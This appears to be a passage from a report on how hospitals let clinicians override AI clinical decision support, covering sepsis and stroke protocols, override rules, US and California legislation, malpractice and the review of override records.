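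| If the AI is unavailable | Ordinary monitor alarms and direct observation | A physician reads every ECG within ten minutes of arrival | Nurses score patients by hand at each set of observations |

If a hospital has 25 minutes to check a sepsis alert, as in the earlier example, handing the alert over after 10 minutes leaves the second person 15. A hospital whose senior physician is often in the operating theatre should name someone else for the 20-minute step.

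The default should be different when the software recommends doing nothing. If it finds no stroke, no fracture or no sepsis, that result must not cancel a test or send a specialist team home until a clinician has responded to it.

Software may also give no alert because it is not working, as happened in the Copenhagen trial, so staff need to know whether it has analysed the patient. The screen should show when the last analysis took place, and if it cannot, the nurse in charge should announce the failure and the time it began. Staff then return to the method they used before. For sepsis, NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* reports that the 2026 guideline favours tools such as the inflammatory response criteria and the modified Early Warning Score over the shorter qSOFA score, which is less sensitive. Nurses can keep a paper version of the scoring tool at the desk. When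 the AI is working again, they should check the time on each alert before acting, since a backlog of alerts may reflect patients' condition two hours earlier.

### Stopping a closed-loop device

An oxygen controller switched to manual could keep its last automatic flow, return to the last flow a clinician chose, or go to a fixed preset. The automatic flow may be the error that prompted the override, and the clinician's last choice may be six hours old. A fixed preset isn't adjusted to the patient, and too much oxygen harms some people with chronic lung disease.

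A safer arrangement is to decide before the device starts. The clinician who switches on automatic control writes a manual fallback on the chart and at the bedside, for example "if stopped, 4 litres a minute", and the team updates it every shift. To stop the device, a nurse then does the following:

1. Presses the manual control and confirms that the screen says "manual".
2. Sets the fallback flow, or a different one if the patient plainly needs it.
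3. Checks the sensor, the tubing and the patient's breathing.
4. Says, "Oxygen is on manual at 4 litres. Nobody restarts automatic control until the doctor has seen him."
5. Stays until the oxygen reading is steady, and looks again five minutes later.

The device must not return to automatic control by itself, even after a restart or a battery change. If it cannot meet that condition, staff should disconnect it and use an ordinary flow meter.

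Drug infusions need their own rule because turning off the automation must not stop the drug. A patient who depends on noradrenaline can lose blood pressure within minutes if the pump stops. When a nurse takes control of an automated vasopressor pump, it should hold its current rate, and the nurse should immediately call a physician to set the next rate.

### First specimen: a sepsis alert in a patient with kidney failure

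*Illustration only, not validated guidance. The doses and times are examples. A hospital's own critical care, kidney and pharmacy specialists would have to set them.*

These steps apply to adults on dialysis or with severe kidney failure. Antibiotics and fluid are separate orders, and neither starts automatically. The alert appears at 14:00.

| Time | Who | Action and wording |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Bedside nurse | Goes to the patient before opening the orders. Looks at breathing, skin, alertness and dialysis access, and measures blood pressure. |
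| 14:03 | Bedside nurse | Opens the alert. Checks the wristband, the times of the data, allergies and fluid limits, and whether the patient looks infected. |
| 14:05 | Bedside nurse to physician | "Sepsis alert, bed 6. She's on dialysis, so I'm holding the full fluid order. I need you here by 14:10 to decide on antibiotics and fluid." |
| 14:10 | Physician | Examines the patient and decides on each order separately. Sepsis probable: blood cultures, then antibiotics. Sepsis only possible: urgent tests and a new decision by 15:00. Blood pressure low: 250 ml of fluid over 15 minutes. Blood pressure normal: no rapid fluid. |
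| 14:15 | Physician | "Probable sepsis, antibiotics now. I'm rejecting the full fluid order because of the dialysis. Give 250 ml, and we both look again at 14:35." The nurse repeats it back. |
| 14:35 | Nurse and physician | Check blood pressure, breathing and lungs. Pressure better: no more fluid for now. Pressure still low: start noradrenaline and call intensive care. Breathing worse: stop the fluid, and call intensive care and the kidney team. |
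| 15:00 | Nurse in charge | Confirms that antibiotics are running if sepsis is probable. |

**If the patient shows signs of shock at any time** (mottled or ashen skin, new confusion, very low blood pressure), the nurse calls for a physician at the bedside within five minutes. The team gives antibiotics and the first 250 ml while preparing noradrenaline, and calls intensive care.

If nobody answers, the nurse in charge goes to the bed at 14:10, and the senior physician takes over at 14:20. No fluid starts by default.

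The cautious fluid dose has some support. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial by Shapiro and others in emergency patients with low blood pressure from early sepsis. Mortality was similar whether patients received earlier vasopressors and less fluid or a larger volume of fluid, but the first group used intensive care more. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a personalised approach that included giving fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it shortened organ support. But patients in earlier trials of restricted fluid had typically received about 30 ml per kilogram before they joined, so those trials did not test withholding the first dose. The choice of 250 ml is a judgement based on the patient's inability to pass excess fluid as urine.

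HealthDay's *Guidelines Released for Management of Sepsis in Adults, Children* reports that the guideline now includes active fluid removal after the initial resuscitation, so the kidney team is on the call list. For a patient on dialysis, fluid removal usually means arranging a dialysis session.

### Second specimen: the AI finds no large-vessel stroke, but the examination suggests one

In a large-vessel stroke, a clot blocks one of the main arteries to the brain, and specialists may be able to remove it if they reach it in time. The software searches for the blockage on a CT angiogram, a scan that uses dye to show the arteries.

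*Illustration only, not validated guidance. The times are examples, and a hospital's own stroke pathway takes priority.*

**Applies to** a hospital that transfers patients elsewhere for clot removal. The patient arrives at 21:00.

| Time | Who | Action and wording |
|---|---|---|
| 21:05 | Emergency physician | Examines the patient, checks blood sugar and writes, before any scan: "Right side weak, cannot speak, eyes turned left. Suspected large-vessel stroke." Alerts the clot-removal centre. |
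| 21:20 | Radiographer | Completes the plain CT and the angiogram, and sends both to the software and the radiologist. |
| 21:25 | Stroke nurse | Reads out the AI result: "No large-vessel occlusion." Cancels nothing. |
| 21:26 | Emergency physician | Checks the name and scan time, whether the software analysed the whole scan, which arteries it covers, and whether the patient's signs have changed. |
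| 21:27 | Emergency physician | "The software finds no large-vessel blockage. My examination still suggests one. Keep the centre on standby. I need a radiologist to read the angiogram by 21:35." |
| 21:28 | Emergency physician and stroke specialist | Decide by phone whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, using the plain CT. They do not wait for the disagreement to end. |
| 21:35 | Radiologist | Phones the result. Blockage: arrange transfer now. No blockage: the stroke specialist sees the patient by video and considers other causes or further scans. |
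| 21:45 | Emergency physician | Repeats the examination and calls the specialist again if the patient is worse. |

**If no radiologist has answered by 21:35:** the clot-removal centre reads the scan and decides on transfer by 21:45.

**If the AI is unavailable or has no result by 21:30:** the same steps apply without it.

**Standing down:** only after a person has read the angiogram and the stroke specialist agrees.

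The examination matters because a negative reading from any imperfect tool is least reassuring in the patients who worry the physician most. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software detects 90% of blockages and correctly clears 95% of patients who have none. If the physician estimates a 50% chance of a blockage after the examination, a negative reading lowers that chance to just under 10%. If the estimate is 10%, a negative reading lowers it to just over 1%.

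Negative readings are also the ones people seldom question. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Much of that gap is probably justified, since most scans show no clot. But a physician who doubts a negative reading is still doing something unusual, so the specimen supplies the wording.

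### How the procedure fails

In ritual checking, staff answer the questions without looking. The log may show checks finished in three seconds, a "yes" to every question for weeks, or one nurse giving the same reason for every override. Outside pressure can produce the same habit. Under SEP-1, the national measure US hospitals use to report sepsis care, one missed element can fail the whole case, and Nguyen and colleagues describe concerns that this shifts attention from the patient to the paperwork. A hospital should remove any question that never changes a decision and move the rest closer to the patient, for example by having the nurse scan the wristband.

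A falling override rate is harder to interpret. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. To find out which, someone has to reread a sample of the scans on which radiologists accepted the AI's findings.

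Another failure is overriding a recommendation without choosing an alternative. The nurse correctly refuses the fluids and everyone agrees, but the patient's low blood pressure goes untreated. In the records, this appears as a rejection with no new order, test or reassessment time entered in the next 15 minutes. Another sign is a reason such as "will monitor", also seen with the Boston dose alerts, with no instruction on when to withhold the drug. The screen can keep a rejection open until the clinician enters an alternative or a time to return.

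The third failure begins after a good decision to override. If the model recalculates every 15 minutes, as Epic's does, a patient whose score stays high could trigger four more alerts in the next hour. Staff start closing them unread, which shows up as a shrinking time between alert and click. Worse, a nurse who comes on duty at 19:00 may see a new alert, unaware of the afternoon's override, and start the fluids that a colleague withheld. The sign of this is an order that contradicts an override from a few hours earlier, with no new finding in between.

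Nguyen and colleagues suggest suppressing alerts during resuscitation. Silencing every alert would hide a real deterioration, so the override should silence only the alert for the order the clinician rejected, and only until the reassessment time. If blood pressure falls or a blood result worsens, the alert should return at once, with the earlier decision and its reason displayed beside it.

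## Who may override, and who answers for the result

In the sepsis example, the nurse holds the fluid order on her own authority, and five minutes later a physician decides what to do with it. A hospital could instead let her refuse the fluids outright, or require a physician's agreement before she delays them. The choice affects how long the patient waits and which mistakes are caught, and it may determine who takes the blame.

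### Four rules for who decides

| Rule | Delay before the override | Error it tends to let through | Effect on hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any licensed clinician may override alone | None | Wrong rejection by one mistaken person | A nurse's refusal stands |
| Override, then notify a senior | None | Wrong rejection, until the senior reverses it | The senior keeps the last word, but the junior acts first |
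| A second person must agree | The time it takes to find and brief someone | Wrong acceptance, if nobody is free or the second person trusts the software too much | Depends on who counts as a second person |
| Only a physician may override | The time it takes to reach a physician | Wrong acceptance that a nurse has noticed and cannot stop | A nurse can only ask |

Even the first rule is limited by what a clinician's licence allows. The rule would have let Adam Hart refuse to give the fluids in Nevada, but he would still have needed a physician to order the dopamine.

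The last two rules are incomplete until the hospital decides what happens to the patient while staff wait for permission. If the recommendation goes ahead in the meantime, the nurse has to carry out the order she is trying to stop. When a litre of fluid runs in over half an hour, the patient receives half a litre during a 15-minute search for a doctor and may be unable to get rid of it. If staff hold the order instead, a patient with septic shock could wait 15 minutes longer for fluid.

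The notification rule avoids this problem only if the senior sees the message. A message sent to an electronic inbox at three in the morning will probably go unread, so the senior should have to acknowledge it.

Reserving overrides for senior staff has less support than one might expect. Experience did not distinguish good bail judges from bad ones, and junior doctors in the Imperial College simulation did about as well as their seniors when they could ask for help. The simulation result supports giving juniors someone to call, which the physician-only rule does indirectly by making the call compulsory.

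### A nurse who needed a doctor's approval

Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) described how a permission rule worked for Melissa Beebe, a UC Davis nurse with 15 years' experience in oncology. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and Beebe was sure the alert was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, which can produce the kind of white cell count that the software associated with infection.

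The hospital's rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after such an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

This is Beebe's account, and the blood test may have been the right decision even if her reasoning was sound. People with leukaemia are prone to serious infections, and drawing blood does little harm compared with missing sepsis. The rule's threat of punishment looks like a bigger problem than its outcome here. A nurse who expects to be disciplined for a mistaken objection has good reason to keep quiet, even when the protocol calls for something dangerous.

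The same article reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter (24%) said that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the decision, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union campaigns on this issue, and the survey recorded what nurses believed, so it does not establish how often the software was wrong. It suggests, however, that "the clinician keeps the final decision" is untrue for many nurses, since roughly 160 of those 250 or so said they could not override the decision on their own.

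### What a second person is worth

Whether an override should require a second clinician's agreement depends on which error does more harm. As before, F is the harm of following wrong advice and R is the harm of rejecting right advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A clinician working alone objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. If the hospital requires agreement, a second clinician also examines the patient, is equally accurate, and makes mistakes independently of the first.

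| | Nobody overrides | One person decides | Two must agree to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 0 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Total harm if F is 6 and R is 9 | 120 | 168 | 72 |
| Total harm if F is 9 and R is 1 | 180 | 52 | 68 |

In the first harm row, missing the treatment is worse than giving it needlessly. In that case, one person overriding alone does more harm than nobody overriding, and two people acting together does the least harm. In the second row, the treatment is dangerous and the patient can safely go without it for a while. Adding a second person in that case does more harm than good, because they sometimes talk the first out of a correct objection.

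With these error rates, the second person helps whenever R is more than a quarter of F, if delay does no harm. In the first harm row, the second opinion prevents 96 units of harm over 32 objections, an average of 3 per objection. Waiting for it is worthwhile for up to half an hour if each minute of delay does 0.1 units of harm, but for only five minutes if each minute does 0.6.

The weakest assumption is that the two people make unrelated mistakes. A second clinician who hears "she looks fine, I'm cancelling this" and agrees without seeing the patient adds only a signature and some delay. One who reads the alert but never sees the patient will tend to share the software's mistakes. The second person should therefore go to the bedside if time allows, or at least ask for the findings before hearing the first person's conclusion.

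### Anyone may stop, two must agree to withhold

These results support a rule that lets anyone stop a harmful action but requires a second person to agree before a potentially life-saving one is withheld. A nurse working alone could then intervene without delay when hesitation is dangerous, and the second person could catch a mistake that would deprive the patient of a treatment they need.

The same act can fit both descriptions. Hart would have said that he was stopping a harmful infusion. His charge nurse could have answered that he was withholding life-saving fluid from a woman with possible sepsis and very low blood pressure. If staff have to decide which description applies during an emergency, the rule has only added another dispute.

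A hospital can avoid most of the argument by distinguishing a hold from a refusal. A hold pauses one order for a set time, and any clinician caring for the patient may place it. A refusal cancels the order, and the hospital decides in advance which refusals need two people. Under this rule, Hart could have held the fluids immediately while someone fetched the physician, and whether he was stopping or withholding them would not have mattered for those few minutes.

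| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Hold rapid fluid for a patient on dialysis | Any nurse, for up to five minutes, while calling a physician |
| Stop an automated increase in a vasopressor | Any nurse, with the pump continuing at its current rate |
| Withhold antibiotics after a sepsis alert when the patient is in shock | Two people, at least one of them a physician |
| Stop resuscitation that an alert triggered | Anyone, if the patient is clearly awake or breathing normally; otherwise the team leader after consulting the team |
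| Raise a patient's triage urgency above the AI's level | One nurse |
| Lower it below the AI's level | A nurse and a second clinician |
| Keep the stroke team on standby after a negative AI reading | Any clinician treating the patient |

*The divisions and times in this table are suggestions, and a hospital would have to test them.*

If raising a patient's level takes one person and lowering it takes two, as in the triage rows, levels will drift upwards, and urgent patients will wait behind some who are not. A department that is already full may prefer to require two people for both changes, or to review raised levels every hour.

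A hold can also become a refusal by neglect if nobody comes and the patient never gets the drug. One person has then withheld treatment without the second opinion. Each hold therefore needs an expiry time, after which staff treat it like any other unresolved doubt. They go ahead if they can easily reverse the step, and otherwise wait for a senior clinician.

The two people may also disagree. The obvious next step is to get a third opinion by telephone, but sometimes a senior clinician will insist on the AI's plan over a nurse's objection. The senior clinician should then examine the patient and sign the order personally, so that it is clear who made the decision. Nobody should have to give a treatment they believe will seriously harm the patient just because a more senior colleague insists on it.

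### The Right to Override Act

A bill in the US Congress would make the individual clinician's authority a matter of federal law. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), numbered S. 2997, on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. It covers employers of health professionals, including hospitals and health plans, and defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an output of a clinical decision support system. Employers that use such systems would have to do the following:

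- **Adopt a policy.** The software may not replace a professional's independent judgement. Professionals may override it "in a timely manner" when they judge that this is appropriate for the patient, or when the law requires it. They must also be able to report outputs that are wrong or biased.
- **Train staff.** Training covers how to use the system, how and when to override it, how its developers built it, and where it may be limited or biased.
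- **Set up a committee.** It must have at least as many non-managers as managers, include any union that represents the staff, and meet at least quarterly. The employer must review its findings.
- **Leave overriders alone.** Employers may not punish a professional for an override that fits the policy. The bill's list of punishments includes dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation, and ten times that for repeat violations.

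Because the bill's test is the professional's own judgement, it seems to rule out both the physician-only rule and the two-person rule whenever the override falls within a nurse's scope of practice. It would still allow a rule that the nurse notify a senior afterwards. The asymmetric rule would need rewording, so that a nurse had to consult a second person before withholding antibiotics but did not need that person's consent. On the calculation above, this change would lose some of the benefit in the cases where a second opinion helps most.

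Hart's case also shows a gap in the bill's definition of decision support. Because the fluid order came from the hospital's protocol, he may have contradicted the hospital rather than the software's output. The definition includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so software that generates the fluid order might also count, but a paper protocol would not. A hospital that wants to protect people like Hart should extend its own policy to any order attached to an AI finding, whatever produced the order.

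The limits on override data may be the most contentious part. Override data means any record of who followed or departed from the system's outputs. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. A monthly chart of override rates for a department of 60 nurses would probably be acceptable, but the same chart for a night shift of two would not. The bill still allows employers to review how well the system performs.

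The U.S. Senate bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a supervisor could look at one nurse's overrides after a patient was harmed. The prohibition on sharing has exceptions for court and administrative proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a violation of law, and for explaining a decision to the patient. A lawyer suing a nurse might therefore be able to see override records that her manager could not.

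### California's AB 2575

California came closer to enacting such protection. The California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), the text of Assembly Bill 2575 as amended on 18 June, barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" overriding or relying on a decision support system. It therefore also covered a nurse who followed the software and got a bad result, whereas S. 2997 protects only those who override. Workers could take complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner.

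Assembly Member Liz Ortega, the bill's author, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that workers also risk blame when they follow a recommendation that fails. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care services* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes her statement. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored the bill, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and accused employers of wanting machines to overrule them.

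Hospitals, health plans, technology groups and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill. Their letter to state senators dated 18 August, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), objected that workers could override a system "without review or supervision" and so ignore potentially life-saving information. It also argued that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistaken override through peer review or discipline.

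The first objection overstates what the June text permitted. That text did not stop a senior from reviewing or reversing an override, and the worker still had to meet the standard of care and stay within their scope of practice. An earlier draft would have required hospitals to notify staff that they may override, but the June amendments removed that requirement.

The objection about discipline is stronger. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert without seeing the patient, and the hospital suspends her. The hospital would say it punished her for failing to examine the patient, while she would say it was for the override. Someone would have to decide which was the real reason.

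The word "solely" was meant to help with this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Ortega accepted it in April in a set of amendments addressing opponents' concerns. The same amendments deleted a statement that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. But "solely" also made the bill easy for employers to evade, since a manager can nearly always find a second reason, such as a late note or a brusque tone.

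Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The word "solely" had been added to make the bill more acceptable. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject, according to the same summary.

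Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for that year. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on AI in health care and on human oversight of it.

AB 1979, which Newsom signed, does not replace the vetoed protection. Another new law, Senate Bill 947, may help a little. Holland & Knight explain that from 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on software output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital used software to rate nurses by how often they depart from sepsis alerts, a low rating alone could not justify a warning letter.

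Hospitals can address the dispute over discipline in their own policies by asking whether they would have treated the clinician the same way for making the same error while agreeing with the software. A nurse who skips the examination and dismisses an alert makes the same mistake as one who skips it and signs the order it recommends. If the hospital disciplines only the first nurse, it is punishing the override. Managers can apply this test to cases already on file without deciding whether the software was right.

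### Malpractice in both directions

In US negligence law, a patient who sues a clinician generally has to show that the care fell below what a reasonably careful clinician would have provided, and that this caused an injury. AI advice does not change that test. A physician who gives a tenfold overdose because an AI system recommended it can still be negligent, and so can one who dismisses a correct warning that a careful colleague would have checked. The employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence, and may also be at fault itself if it bought a poor system or wrote a bad protocol.

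Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), considered each combination of whether the AI's advice is correct, whether it recommends standard care, and whether the physician follows it. They concluded that the law at the time encouraged physicians to provide standard care whatever the AI recommended. AI would then be useful mainly for confirming what physicians already intended to do, and much of its potential benefit would be lost.

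When several parties may be at fault, the developer or the hospital can try to shift the blame to the bedside clinician, for example by arguing that the clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal link between the defendant's mistake and the injury. A defendant who wins that argument owes nothing. AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from making this argument.

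The California Legislature's text expressly let defendants present evidence of comparative fault, meaning each party's share of the blame. The bar was therefore narrower than suggested by supporters such as National Nurses United, which stated that companies could no longer use a health worker as a scapegoat to defend themselves against liability. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm after a nurse follows a dangerous recommendation, and a jury holds the developer 60% responsible and the nurse 40%. Setting aside special rules on damages, the developer would owe $600,000. If its superseding-cause defence succeeded, the developer would owe nothing, and the nurse would not be immune in either case.

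That defence remains available in California after the veto, though an existing law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. How well the defence works should depend on foreseeability, because courts are less willing to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the defendant could have expected it. A developer would have trouble arguing that it could not have expected a hurried nurse to accept a wrong dose, because clinicians often accepted bad advice in experiments where they had plenty of time.

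### What mock jurors decided

Two experiments have tested how ordinary people assign blame when a physician and an AI system disagree. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, who each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants judged whether the physician had acted reasonably.

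Physicians who were advised to provide standard care fared better if they accepted the advice. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. Jurors therefore seem to favor standard care less strongly than Price and colleagues assumed, and a physician who accepts unusual advice may face less extra risk than lawyers would predict.

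In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to consider a malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Versions of the case differed in what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

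| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and its all-clear readings are seldom wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but many of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI finding made the radiologist look worse in both stories. The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the gaps between the first two rows could be chance with about 130 people per group. Information about false alarms made a large difference for the brain bleed, but the 5.6-point drop for lung cancer could also be chance.

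These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate or hear opposing experts. They judged physicians, so the results are weak evidence of how a jury would treat a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert. Bernstein and colleagues also did not test the opposite case, in which a radiologist accepts a false finding and the patient undergoes a needless procedure.

Even so, a clinician who read both studies might conclude that following the software is legally safer, regardless of the patient's condition. That would push staff towards accepting wrong recommendations. The surgical trainee in Mastrianni and colleagues' study who expected to be afraid of contradicting the AI may have judged the risk accurately.

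The false-alarm result suggests one way to reduce that pressure. If a hospital knows that only 12% of its sepsis alerts are correct, it should give staff that figure and keep a dated record of it, so that a court can see what a reasonable nurse would have known when she dismissed an alert. The figure would not excuse a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient.

A written protocol could also help a clinician who followed it, but courts often admit a hospital's own policies as evidence of the standard of care. If the protocol requires a physician at the bedside within five minutes and the night shift has one physician for 40 patients, the hospital has written a standard it will regularly fail to meet. A ten-minute limit that staff can meet would be safer for clinicians, and also for patients whose condition allows the wait. For patients who cannot wait that long, the hospital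 needs another physician or a rule that lets the nurse act alone.

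## Recording and reviewing overrides

If any nurse may hold a fluid order on their own authority, the hospital has to check afterwards whether nurses who do so are usually right. Published research offers few examples of how to do this. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of how such tools perform in use, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

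### The smallest useful record

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision from the record, but staff will skip a form that takes more than a few seconds to fill in. The form below uses the earlier example of a sepsis alert in a dialysis patient.

| Item | Example | Who or what enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Sepsis alert at 14:00, with orders for antibiotics and a full fluid dose | Software |
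| Version and alert threshold | Version 2.1, threshold 20 | Software |
| Data behind the recommendation | Blood pressure from 13:50, blood count from 11:15 | Software, as a saved copy |
| First judgement, if the protocol asks for one | "Unwell, infection possible" | Clinician, before opening the alert |
| Decision on each order | Antibiotics accepted, full fluid dose rejected | Clinician, one touch each |
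| Reason | Contraindication | Clinician, one touch |
| Alternative | 250 ml, look again at 14:35 | Software, from the new order |
| People and times | Nurse held the fluid at 14:05, physician rejected it at 14:15 | Software, from logins |
| Outcome | Whether she had sepsis, and how she was the next day | Reviewer, later |

Without the saved copy, a reviewer could see a value that the clinician never saw, because a laboratory may correct a result an hour later. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A reviewer can then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. The initial decision also shows whether a clinician who accepted the advice already agreed with it.

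Acceptances need to be recorded in the same way as overrides, because a system's performance depends on how clinicians use it as well as on the model. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review that discusses AI treatment advice, makes this point. The log should also have a separate category for unanswered alerts, which would otherwise look like rejections.

During the emergency, staff need to enter only the decision and the reason. In a resuscitation, even that can wait, provided someone notes the time. Staff can complete the rest by the end of the shift. The system should show when late entries were made, because people remember their reasons differently once they know how the patient fared. In Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?*, the lawyer Kenneth Rashbaum asks how an emergency physician will recall the basis for an override when a lawsuit arrives months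 or years later. If the system has no field for the reason, he advises putting it in the progress notes.

### What staff enter when the screen demands a reason

Many hospitals already collect reasons for overriding drug alerts, but most of what they collect is useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock et al., 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where physicians had to choose a reason from a menu. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for 43.3%, so about four in five entries contained no reason. Physicians typed a comment for fewer than 1% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

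A plausible reason for an override may not match what the clinician did next. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, taken from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They judged 338 appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but only 43 (35.5%) did the monitoring. Missing reasons were less worrying, since the notes contained a possible reason in 70 of the 80 cases where the prescriber had picked "other" and typed nothing.

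Software can check whether some of these intentions were carried out. If a nurse records that she will repeat the blood pressure at 14:35, the system can look for a reading and notify the nurse in charge if there is none. Colleagues should also be able to see the entry. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some reasons on hospitals' override menus deferred to another person, although other users often could not see the reasons.

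Clinicians may give better answers when they receive fewer alerts and choose from a short menu of responses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a sepsis model in two San Diego emergency departments. It sent about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses closed only 5.9% without choosing a response. Because the responses were specific, the researchers could link them to treatment. For an 80-year-old man with sepsis and a certain level of illness, they estimated that antibiotics would be given 14.5 hours after triage if the nurse had chosen "No Infection Suspected" and 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse had chosen "Will Notify MD Immediately".

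Part of that gap probably reflects infections that were hard to recognise. But every patient in the first group had sepsis, and a nurse had recorded not suspecting an infection, so their charts are good ones to review first.

An optional comment field is worth keeping if someone reads the comments. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes 68 alert malfunctions that researchers had collected from US institutions. Five were found because a student happened to read what clinicians had typed while overriding alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then looked for malfunctions systematically by classifying every alert rule with at least ten comments.

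The five reason buttons suggested earlier do not cover the common case in which a clinician agrees with the advice but cannot carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Altitude, sorts overrides by cause: information the system lacks, real disagreement, shortage of time or staff, a conflicting hospital rule, and a clinician's lack of skill or confidence. The advice may well be right in the last three cases. A sixth button, "agree, but cannot do it now", would keep some of these overrides from counting against the software and could also call for help. It would miss others, because few clinicians will admit on a screen that they don't know how to do something.

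### Why a raw override rate means little

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are unsafe, and that clinicians stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones, as the intensive care physicians did in the Imperial College simulation. On average, this would happen:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 41.5 | 275.5 | 317 |
| Accepted | 8.5 | 674.5 | 683 |
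| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Clinicians override about 317 recommendations, of which only 13% are unsafe. A committee that saw only these overrides might conclude that staff were obstructive, although they caught most of the 50 unsafe recommendations. Staff who override at random could have the same override rate but stop only about 16 of the 50.

The override rate also changes little when the software gets worse. If the share of unsafe recommendations doubled from 5% to 10%, the override rate would rise only from 31.7% to 34.4%.

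A review of overrides would never find the eight or nine unsafe recommendations that staff accepted, which are the ones that reached patients. These make up only about 1.2% of acceptances, so a random sample of 50 acceptances would contain none of them more than half the time. The hospital should add a targeted sample, such as acceptances after which the patient deteriorated, someone cancelled the order within an hour, or the final dose was far from the clinician's first choice. It should report the two samples separately, because the targeted one will make problems with accepted recommendations look more common than they are. It should also review patients who developed sepsis without any alert, even though there is no decision to record for them.

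### Judging individual cases

A reviewer who knows that the patient died is more likely to find the decision careless. Joan Cerniglia-Lowensen, a defence lawyer quoted by Relias Media, tells jurors that they cannot work backwards from the outcome and must consider what the physician knew at the time.

Hospital reviewers can apply the same principle in two stages. They first receive only what the clinician knew or could have found within the time limit, with names removed, and judge whether the decision was reasonable. This material includes findings that nobody checked for, such as a dialysis catheter under the gown. They record that judgement, then read the rest of the chart and decide whether the AI's advice was right for the patient. A nurse who dismissed an alert without seeing the patient decided badly even if there turned out to be no sepsis, while one who examined the patient and followed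 the protocol may have been reasonable in rejecting an alert that proved correct.

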